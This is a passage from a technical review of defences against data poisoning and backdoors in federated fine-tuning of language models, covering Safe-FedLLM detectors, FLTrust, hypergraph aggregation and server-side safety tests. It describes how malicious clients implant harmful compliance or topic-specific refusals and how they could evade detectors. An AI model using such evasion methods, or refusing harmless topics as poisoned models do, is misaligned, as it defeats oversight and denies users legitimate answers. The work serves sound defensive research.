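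Ye, Tao, Li and their colleagues didn't test clipping alone against harmful data, so the evidence against clipping is mostly indirect. FLAME combines clipping with clustering, and the clustering may explain its mixed results. Tao and colleagues' classifier scales its input to unit length before separating harmful updates from honest ones, so it can use only the input's direction.

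## Trained detectors and newer aggregation rules

If harmful updates differ from honest ones mainly in direction, a defence has to identify which direction to check. In Safe-FedLLM, Tao and colleagues learn this direction beforehand by training a classifier on labelled updates, and the server uses the classifier's scores to weight each client. Their results are the best evidence that harmful updates can be distinguished from honest ones.

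### How the detector works

The classifier uses only the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. After $t$ local steps, these have changed by $B_t - B_0$. The server strings the entries of the changes together into one vector $x$, scales it to unit length and computes the score

$$s = \sigma\!\left(a^\top \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} + c\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets $a$ and $c$ so that malicious updates score close to 1 and benign ones close to 0. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

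For Llama3.1-8B, the adapter has 3.41 million weights, which is consistent with applying LoRA to two attention matrices per layer. If that is the setup, $x$ has 40,960 entries, about 1.2% of the adapter.

Tao and colleagues obtained the labelled examples by simulating client training with half the clients malicious and keeping the updates from the first ten rounds. The simulation used the same four datasets as the federated runs but excluded the data that the federated clients would use.

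The defence has three variants:

- Step-Level scores the update after each of a client's ten local steps. The client's weight is the share of its steps that look benign, with older rounds counting for less.
- Client-Level scores only the final update, turns the score into a weight and averages this over the rounds in which the client took part.
- Shadow-Level makes each client train a second adapter, the shadow, which serves only for detection. If a share $\rho$ of the shadow's steps look malicious, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, so three suspicious steps out of ten cut it to 0.08.

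The server multiplies these weights by the clients' data sizes and averages the updates as usual. It skips the round if the mean weight is below 0.2. When three clients take part, one honest client with full weight is enough to keep the round, so the defence doesn't need an honest majority.

### How well it protects the model

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the three variants brought Llama3.1-8B's Rule score to between 84 and 92, compared with 52 for FedAvg and 60 for Multi-Krum. The table gives Rule scores for all runs with three malicious clients out of ten.

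| Model and data | No attack | Step | Client | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 91 | 89 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama, WildChat, BeaverTails | 85 | 81 | 82 | 79 |
| Llama, LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 91 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Llama, WildChat, MaliciousGen | 82 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen, LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 98 | 70 | 69 | 98 |
| Qwen, WildChat, BeaverTails | 97 | 84 | 84 | 98 |
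| Qwen, LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 98 | 93 | 83 | 97 |
| Qwen, WildChat, MaliciousGen | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 |

On Llama, every variant recovered at least 83% of the drop in both Rule and MD-Judge scores. Usefulness was mostly maintained, although Step-Level's MT-1 score with WildChat and BeaverTails was 3.0, compared with 4.2 without an attack.

Qwen2.5-7B is harder. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Step-Level and Client-Level did worse than DnC, which scored 81 without labelled examples. Only Shadow-Level worked well on both models.

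Client-Level may fall short partly because its formula never fully excludes a malicious client. A client with the highest possible malicious score still gets a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a client with a score of zero. Even with perfect scores, the three malicious clients would account for about 7% of the combined update on average, down from 30% under FedAvg.

Shadow-Level also kept Llama's Rule scores high, between 78 and 94, when half the clients were malicious. Its MD-Judge scores stayed near 75 with LMSYS-Chat but fell to 42 and 37 with WildChat, compared with 54 and 53 without an attack. The detector missed almost nothing in these runs, so the drop may come from having only five honest clients to learn from.

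With 30% malicious clients, the Shadow-Level classifier made no mistakes on Llama. Client-Level caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 7.5% of the benign ones. These percentages fit a total of 60 client updates, or 20 rounds with three clients each, so they probably don't cover the other 80 rounds. The counts also imply 20 malicious updates for every pair of datasets, which suggests that all these runs used the same draws of clients.

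### What the labels add

A simple model shows how a classifier can succeed where Krum fails. Suppose that all updates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 along each of 40,960 directions, and that harmful training adds a shift of 6 along one of them. A classifier that has learned this direction can ignore the others, and with a threshold halfway between the honest and harmful averages, it errs in about 0.1% of cases. Krum instead adds up squared differences along all the directions. For two honest updates, this sum averages 81,920, with a standard deviation of about 570. The harmful shift raises the average by only 36, which is too small to distinguish from the random variation.

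The direction of an update can therefore carry a clear signal that rules comparing unlabelled updates miss. This would explain why the classifier succeeds even though malicious clients didn't stand out in Ye and colleagues' similarity map, which used no labels. Tao and colleagues also plot the updates and get two separate groups, but their plot partly relies on linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the view that best separates the groups.

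The experiments don't isolate the effect of labels, though. The standard aggregators compared three updates at a time using the whole adapter, while the classifier scored each client separately using first-layer $B$ matrices. Nobody has run Krum or a clustering rule on those matrices, so some of the classifier's advantage could come from the choice of weights.

Rules that need no labelled examples can also work if malicious updates are unusually similar to each other. Chen and colleagues link two clients whenever their updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. For each client, the server then measures how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. It clusters the clients on these three measures and rejects the outliers. Against five backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method caught 95.5% of malicious updates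 and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. Clustering compressed updates directly was much less effective, with attack success rates between 25% and 78%.

Those detection rates come from attacks that taught one narrow behaviour, insulting replies, in experiments where all ten clients took part in every round. A lone attacker would have no other attackers to agree with, and a round of three clients would leave almost no network to analyse. Results on compliance with harmful requests were good but varied more across models. With the trigger present, the defended Qwen2.5-7B complied with almost no harmful requests, while Mistral-7B complied with up to 18% and Llama with up to 21%, depending on the backdoor.

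*INDEXGUARD* needs even less information. Each client reports only which entries of its adapter changed most, and the server filters out groups of clients with suspicious lists. The idea resembles Dim-Krum's focus on the largest differences. *INDEXGUARD* reports results for backdoors and ordinary accuracy.

### Starting values, base models and drift

Safe-FedLLM's classifier works only if the clients' adapters start from the same random values as the adapters it was fitted to. The gradient shows why. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss for the full weight matrix, the gradient for $B$ is

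$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\, G A^\top.$$

Two clients with identical data but different random $A$ matrices would therefore send changes in $B$ that are uncorrelated on average. Tao and colleagues warn that real federations may find it hard to guarantee matching values. Matching them should be easier if the server hands out the starting adapter, because the server can also train the classifier from it.

A different base model also needs a new classifier. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar limit for finished adapters downloaded from public collections. A statistic computed from the weights separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, but it needed recalibration for each base model.

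Step-Level and Client-Level freeze each client's weight after round 20 to cope with the drift of updates over the rounds. A malicious client could therefore train honestly for 20 rounds, then switch to harmful data and keep its good weight for the remaining 80. Freezing also requires every client to participate at least once in the first 20 rounds. Nearly all do when three of ten clients participate per round. With three of 100, any given client has a 54% chance of missing all 20 rounds.

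Shadow-Level doesn't need freezing, because the shadow adapter is separate from the shared model. But clients train the shadow themselves and the server never adds it to the model, so a malicious client could train its shadow on harmless chats and its real adapter on harmful answers. The harmful-data attacker follows the protocol and so wouldn't do this, but an attacker who broke that rule could defeat Shadow-Level, the variant with the best results. Step-Level has a similar weakness, because it relies on clients to report their intermediate updates truthfully. Client-Level is safer in this respect because it scores the update that the server actually uses.

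An attacker receives the base model and the starting adapter, so it could also build its own copy of the classifier and mix ordinary chats into its harmful data until its updates pass. This would weaken the attack, but Tao and colleagues didn't test how much damage would remain. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which classifies finished adapters by their weights, also generally assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector.

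### Harmful data the detector has not seen

Tao and colleagues tested their classifier on new examples but not on new kinds of harmful data. The malicious updates in training and the attacks in testing both came from BeaverTails and MaliciousGen, while the benign updates came from chat logs. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise which dataset an update came from. If so, it could miss an attacker who uses different data, or penalise an honest client that trains on refusals.

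Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Safe-FCL*. They sorted 49,765 question-and-answer pairs into five kinds of harm, such as privacy and digital security. The detectors learned four kinds one after another, and then had to classify updates from the fifth (discrimination and interpersonal harm) without further training. The benign data included refusals of harmful requests, so recognising a harmful topic wasn't enough.

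The table shows accuracy in percent on the fifth kind, for two orders of learning the other four.

| Detector | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Level | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Client-Level | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Shadow-Level | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| Safe-FCL | 96.6 | 95.9 |

Much of the signal evidently carries over to a new topic, but these figures need some caution. If 70% of the test updates were benign, as in the training examples, a detector that labeled everything benign would score 70%. Shadow-Level's accuracy also changed by 17 points when only the order of learning changed. And testing on a new topic isn't the same as testing on a new style of data, since about a third of all the pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, one family of safety data.

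Retraining a detector on new harms can also make it worse at detecting earlier ones. The three Safe-FedLLM detectors lost 11 to 17 points of accuracy on earlier kinds of harm when the harms came in the second order, but almost none when they came in the first.

Ma and colleagues also measured the safety of the resulting model, Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the ten clients were malicious. Training ran for 100 rounds per kind of harm, and the server drew three clients in each round. The table gives the Rule score after each stage of the first order, averaged over the kinds of harm covered by then.

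| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 47 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| FLAME | 64 | 70 | 51 | 59 |
| Step-Level | 84 | 90 | 56 | 91 |
| Client-Level | 62 | 72 | 50 | 74 |
| Shadow-Level | 53 | 91 | 81 | 92 |
| Safe-FCL | 90 | 93 | 85 | 93 |

The trained detectors always beat FedAvg, but their protection was much less consistent than in Tao and colleagues' own runs. Shadow-Level did worse than FLAME at the first stage, when its detector was only 75% accurate. Accurate detection isn't enough by itself. At the third stage, Client-Level classified 91% of updates correctly, but the model was only about five points safer than with FedAvg.

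This comparison is less decisive for two reasons. Ma and colleagues report no run without attackers, so part of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with the attack. They may also have tuned the competing method less carefully than their own.

Their method, Safe-FCL, retrains the detector for each new kind of harm while blocking changes along the directions that mattered for earlier ones. It also compares each part of a client's adapter with that part's past behaviour, and shrinks the unusual parts if the detector already rates the client as suspicious. Like Shadow-Level, it bases its client scores on training runs separate from the updates the server combines. Ma and colleagues leave attackers who adapt or coordinate to future work.

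### Hypergraph message passing

Other new rules look for malicious clients without any labelled examples. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that ran the medical and mathematics experiments) published one in October 2026 that compares clients in groups as well as in pairs. A hypergraph is a network in which a single link can join more than two points. In each round, the server

1. computes how each client has changed the products $BA$, and compresses this into a short list of features with a small neural network,
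2. forms a group around each client from its nearest neighbours,
3. averages the features within each group and passes the averages back to the members, which is the "message passing",
4. trains the network to reconstruct from the new features which clients belong together, and
5. gives each client a weight proportional to $p_k e^{-\zeta_k/\tau}$.

Here $p_k$ is the client's share of the data and $\tau$ controls how strict the rule is. The suspicion score $\zeta_k$ grows with the reconstruction error and with the change in the client's features since the previous round. Working with products avoids the problem that different $A$ and $B$ matrices can describe the same change.

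The rule relies on malicious clients fitting badly into the pattern of groups or behaving inconsistently over time. Clients that train on harmful data in every round may do neither, and several of them could form a stable group that is easy to reconstruct.

Li and colleagues tested a different threat, in which attackers could write their own updates as long as the resulting change to the model stayed below a fixed size. Two of the seven clients were malicious. The models were small versions of Qwen-2.5 (about 0.5 billion weights) and Llama-3.2 (about 1.2 billion), fine-tuned to sort news articles or questions by topic.

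Average accuracy was 89% and 91% on news, and 61% and 67% on questions. These are 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the best of Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust, which compares each client's update with one the server trains on clean data. The comparison includes neither plain averaging nor a run without attackers, so it doesn't show how much damage the attack could do.

The weights are more informative. On news, the weights of both malicious clients fell to nearly zero, and all five honest clients kept their influence. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers, but it excluded one honest client for most of the run.

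Li and colleagues report accuracy, perplexity and the entropy of the model's predictions, but none of these measures safety. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so a model that confidently explains how to do something dangerous would also have low entropy. *FedLNS* also uses perplexity and entropy to measure success, and its entropy rose by only 1% as the malicious share went from zero to 40%.

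### Zero-order tuning

Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, limit what a client can send in the first place. In their method, CyBeR-0, clients don't have to compute gradients. The server and all clients use a shared seed to generate the same random direction $z$, with length 1. Each client measures its loss $F_i$ a small distance $\mu$ ahead of the current weights $w$ and the same distance behind, and sends one number:

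$$g_i = d\,\frac{F_i(w+\mu z)-F_i(w-\mu z)}{2\mu},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. The server takes a trimmed mean of these numbers and moves the model along $z$ by a proportional amount, in the direction that lowers the loss. A Byzantine client can lie about its number, but it can't choose the direction of the step. If the server trims enough values, the result also stays within the honest clients' range.

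Egger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on three classification tasks. Three of the 12 clients were Byzantine and sent crafted numbers, such as ones with the sign reversed or ones chosen to survive the trimming. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| Logical relation between sentences (SNLI) | 84.3 | 76.1 |
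| Type of question (TREC) | 94.7 | 87.7 |

These tests measured success only by accuracy, and none included an attacker that trained on bad data. The closest case was label flipping on MNIST digits, with ten of 40 clients malicious. CyBeR-0 reached 87.6% accuracy in that case, compared with 80.8% for ordinary gradients with the same trimmed mean. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 91.0%.

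The theory is further from practice than these results suggest. A guarantee that holds with 99% probability for nine honest clients and 20,000 steps needs about 1,100 random directions per step, but the main fine-tuning tests used one.

There is also little reason to expect the trimmed mean to protect against harmful data. For a gradient $g$, the average of $d\,z\,(z^\top g)$ over many random directions is $g$, so over many steps the model changes in much the same way as in ordinary training. A malicious client that truthfully reports its loss on harmful answers would often send numbers of ordinary size. The trimmed mean would keep many of them, just as the median let through small, consistent shifts among the medical clients.

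## What a server can test in practice

A server can apply an update to the model and test what changes, instead of looking for unusual numbers in the update. This can catch harmful updates that look like honest ones, but only if the server has test data on which those updates do measurable harm.

### Error rates, losses and a trusted update

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tried the most direct version. The server keeps a small validation set. For each client $i$, it compares the model built from all the updates with the model built from all except client $i$'s:

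$$I_i = E_{\text{with } i} - E_{\text{without } i},$$

where $E$ is the error rate on the validation set. The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest $I_i$, where $c$ is the number of attackers it prepares for, and aggregates the rest. A second version uses the loss instead of the error rate, and a third removes every client that either version would remove.

The test used a simple digit classifier, 100 validation images and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers crafted their updates to defeat Krum (first row) or the trimmed mean (other rows). The table gives the test error in percent.

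| Rule | No attack | Attacked | With error check | With loss check | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |

The loss check fully protected the trimmed mean and the median, but Krum remained badly damaged, probably because its result comes from one client. If the attackers send similar updates, leaving out the selected one lets Krum select another of theirs. The checks also remove $c$ clients whether or not anyone is attacking, and Fang and colleagues note that this slows learning from new kinds of data.

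Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the server's data to produce an update for comparison. In each round the server trains on a clean "root" dataset of about 100 examples and obtains its own update $g_0$. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with weights proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big),$$

so an update that points away from the server's has no influence.

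When a fifth of the clients were malicious, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the error on CIFAR-10 photographs to 72% under the trimmed mean and 81% under plain averaging. Under FLTrust, the error was 20%, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust also doesn't require a majority of clients to be honest. It withstood attacks adapted to it when up to 40% of clients were malicious on all six datasets, and up to 60% on some.

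The root data must resemble the clients' data, though. In one digit-recognition experiment, the error rate under attack rose from 12% to 86% as a single digit's share of the root data rose from 60% to 80%. On CIFAR-10, a root dataset with 80% of its examples from one class ruined the model even without an attack.

A representative root dataset is hard to define for a chat model. If it contains ordinary chats, the server's update teaches direct and detailed answers, and a harmful update may well point in the same direction. Suppose honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the server's update and harmful ones 0.15. If three of ten clients are malicious, they would then hold 24% of the total weight, down from 30%. If the root dataset contains only refusals, an honest client with medical exam questions could lose all its influence. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, which would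 help the attackers who teach refusals on one topic.

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on FLTrust's final error for any number of malicious clients, but they assume that the root data and all clients' data come from one distribution. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $m$ is the size of the root dataset. For four million adapter weights and 100 examples, this factor is 200. Their experiments covered images and phone sensor data. In their hypergraph study, Li and colleagues tested FLTrust on small language models, but they measured only how well the models sorted texts by topic.

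### What a usefulness test misses

All these checks depend on what the server measures. In the scores that Ye and colleagues report for plain averaging, the harmful-data attack barely changes ordinary performance. Each cell gives the score without the attack, then the score with it.

| Honest data | Harmful data | MT-1 | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 4.19 → 4.14 | 66 → 26 |
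| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 4.19 → 4.19 | 66 → 11 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 4.75 → 4.54 | 43 → 12 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 4.75 → 4.40 | 43 → 6 |

With LMSYS-Chat, usefulness fell by at most 1% while the safety score fell by more than half. Usefulness fell further with WildChat, but by no more than the differences between honest runs. When Ye and colleagues ran seven aggregation rules on WildChat with no attackers, the MT-1 scores ranged from 4.36 to 4.75, so a score of 4.40 would not have been evidence of an attack.

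A coding test would have misled the server. In the runs that mixed chat with code, the model trained without an attack solved 17.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The attacked models solved 14.6% with FedAvg, 17.7% with Krum and 18.3% with DnC. These differences are only a few problems out of 164, but a server that chose the model that solved the most would have picked the attacked DnC model, whose MD-Judge score was 12 instead of 42.

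A server can learn little about a model's safety from its usefulness, even when every client is honest. Al Mamun and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with ten honest clients, once with 3% safety examples in their data and once without. The usefulness score (MT-1) was 4.23 with the safety examples and 4.24 without them, while the safety score (MD-Judge) dropped from 95 to 38.5 without them.

### What a safety test misses

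A server could test the finished model's safety directly. This would catch the plain harmful-data attack but miss the topic-refusal attack, in which malicious clients teach the model to refuse harmless questions about one subject.

When two of ten clients taught the model to refuse nearly all questions about one political party, its MT-1 score was 4.20 if the attackers changed only their data and 4.18 if they also changed the training loss. Its MD-Judge scores were 92.5 and 90, compared with 95 for the honest model. Al Mamun and colleagues calculated MD-Judge scores from 200 harmful prompts, so these differences amount to five and ten prompts. Chance alone could produce a gap of about five points, or ten prompts.

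A test for excessive refusals would help only if it included questions about the party. If one of 200 ordinary test questions concerned the party, the attack would add about half a percentage point to the overall refusal rate. The simpler attack also made the model refuse 13% of questions on other topics, which such a test might reveal, but with the changed loss the model refused 2% of them.

Backdoors are even harder to test for, because only the attacker knows the trigger. An attacker who knows the safety test can also prepare for it. AdvBench is public, so a malicious client could train the model to refuse prompts like those in AdvBench but comply with another kind of harmful request. A private test set would make this harder but would still cover only the harms its designers thought of.

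### Testing each client's update on harmful prompts

To find which client did the damage, the server could add each client's update to the current model separately, give each resulting model a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. A test of the finished model can't show which client was responsible. The per-client test combines the leave-one-out idea of Fang and colleagues with a safety score.

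A server's test may work on a model that already refuses harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, LoRA training on 100 harmless examples left the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct intact, whereas in *RefusalGuard* ten harmful examples weakened the same model's refusal signals. One round of local training uses roughly 100 examples (160 in the chat experiments), so honest and harmful updates could have clearly different effects. The difference isn't always clear, because the same harmless examples did weaken refusals in a version of the model with extra safety training.

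The test would take a lot of computation. With three clients per round for 100 rounds, testing each client's update on 200 prompts would require the server to generate 60,000 answers, more than the 48,000 examples the clients train on. The server could avoid most of this computation by generating only the first few words of each answer, which usually show whether it is a refusal. It could also skip generation and measure how likely the model is to give a fixed refusal. Both shortcuts would miss cases where the model apologises and then complies.

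Counting refusals is also imprecise, since the margin of error on 200 prompts is about 10 points. In the first row of the table above, the Rule score ended 33 points lower than in the run without an attack, an average drop of a third of a point per round. A malicious update has more effect alone than after the server averages it with others, but a single test could still easily miss that effect. Measuring changes in the probability of a refusal on the same prompts would be more sensitive, and the server could add up those changes over rounds, as FoolsGold does with updates.

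Honest clients are the harder problem, because their data can weaken refusals too. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of each honest client's chats with programming tasks, the model's MD-Judge score fell from 66 to 42 without any attacker. *FedDetox* studies clients who hold toxic examples without knowing it. About 40% of the training pool was harmful, and a program that repeatedly rewords harmful requests to get past refusals succeeded in 77% of its attacks on the trained model, a small version of Qwen2.5. A server that rejected every update that lowered safety would exclude such clients along with the attackers, and might lose its only source of medical or programming knowledge.

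Whether that is a mistake depends on the server operator's goal. An operator who wants to expel attackers needs to know why an update weakens refusals, which the test can't show. The cause hardly matters if the operator only wants a safe model, and the operator can test and repair the combined model instead.

Ye and colleagues took this second route by adding training after the last round. They applied the same repair to models from seven aggregation rules, all trained under attack on LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. MD-Judge scores rose from between 24 and 28 before the repair to between 82 and 88 after it, and the choice of aggregator made almost no difference. The repair also raised the score of a model trained by honest WildChat clients from 43 to 75.

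The source of the repair data mattered much more. Examples from an existing dataset brought the attacked models to between 13 and 44, while examples the damaged model generated itself brought them to between 58 and 73.

This kind of repair may not remove a behaviour the server doesn't know about. In a test outside federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues took a model with planted topic refusals and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, the model still refused about a quarter of questions on the chosen party.

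### When the server can't see single updates

Many of these defences need each client's update separately, but a server that uses secure aggregation to protect its clients' privacy receives only the sum of their updates. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that this also prevents the server from holding clients accountable for what they send.

Like Krum and the median, FLTrust, Safe-FedLLM and tests of single updates are therefore incompatible with secure aggregation. Special protocols can compute a robust rule on encrypted updates, or let a client prove that its update is short enough without revealing it, but they add computation and communication. The server could also form small groups and see only each group's total, much like bucketing. However, if ten clients are paired at random and three are attackers, there is a two-thirds chance that the attackers land in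 different pairs and contaminate three of the five totals, a majority.

BaFFLe avoids the problem by testing the combined model. In each round, a random set of clients checks the new model on their own data. Each client compares the model's errors on every class with those of earlier models, and votes to reject the update if the errors have changed too much. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, this method detected up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false alarm rate below 5%. The clients had no examples of the backdoor, but they could detect it because planting it changed the model's other errors.

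A chat model has no fixed classes, and voters who test it on ordinary conversations would mostly measure usefulness, which the harmful-data attack does not affect. To detect the attack, they would need harmful requests to test with. Malicious clients can also vote, so BaFFLe assumes that honest clients form a majority in each round.

Rejecting whole rounds works only if attacks are rare. In the chat experiments, a perfect detector would have discarded about 71 of the 100 rounds. If all ten clients took part every time, it would discard every round and the model would learn nothing. Repairing the model after training avoids this problem and works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the final model.

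### How many clients are malicious in deployed systems

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers assume far too many attackers. The papers they examined typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control about 250 million phones. The authors, two of whom worked at Google, consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who only change data, and 0.01% for those who write their own updates.

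The lower figure reflects the difficulty and expense of the attack. An attacker who writes model updates must break into each device, avoid detection and keep up with changes in the app. At an estimated $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million in hardware alone. An insider who could reach a large share of users through the app would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

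Large federations also sample few clients per round. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50, only about 5% of rounds include an attacker. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, attackers at the realistic limits lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% by changing their training data and to 82.9% by writing their updates directly. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, even 1% malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm clipping is enough and takes much less computation than rules that compare every pair of updates.

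Their evidence concerns attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs, tested on images and shopping records. They note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it can't ruin overall accuracy even without them. The harmful-data attack is more like the backdoor, because it changes one kind of behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

A small share of poisoned data can be enough to change a model's behavior on a narrow topic. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the training data and got Llama2-7B to refuse 73% of questions about one party's health policy. They used ordinary fine-tuning with many passes over the same examples, so the result doesn't show that 0.2% of clients could do the same in a federation. It is still a good reason not to treat a low share of malicious clients as proof of safety.

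Shejwalkar and colleagues describe deployments for next-word prediction in Gboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank. They report that all three used plain averaging. According to *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, plain averaging was still the production default in 2026, even though the Flower framework includes robust aggregation rules.

### A small group tuning a language model

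A few hospitals or banks that tune a model together can't assume that attackers will be a tiny share of the clients. In a group of ten, one malicious member is 10% of the clients, a hundred times the share an attacker could realistically control among phones. One malicious client in ten was enough to do serious damage in the chat experiments. In the topic-refusal experiments, one malicious client produced an average refusal rate of 59% across four targets.

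Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that deliberate attacks with crafted updates are unlikely when participants sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution for tampering with training. This argument is persuasive for known institutions with something to lose, but weaker if anyone can join or if a member would profit from a model that refuses questions about a competitor.

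Contracts also do little about bad data that a member collects by accident or receives from its own users. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this case with 50 organisations and found that data poisoning had no effect, even when they placed all the malicious users in a few organisations, because the many clean organisations outweighed the bad ones. A group of ten has far fewer clean members to dilute the harm, and the researchers again measured only accuracy.

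A small group has some practical advantages. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, all members of such a group take part in every round, which avoids the unlucky random selections of members that damaged the chat experiments. Members also have the staff and computers to inspect their own data before training. *FedDetox* uses a filter with 25 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone, to flag unsafe requests. It then trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. With the filter, the model complied with 14% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The filter protects only against careless members, because a malicious member would switch it off.
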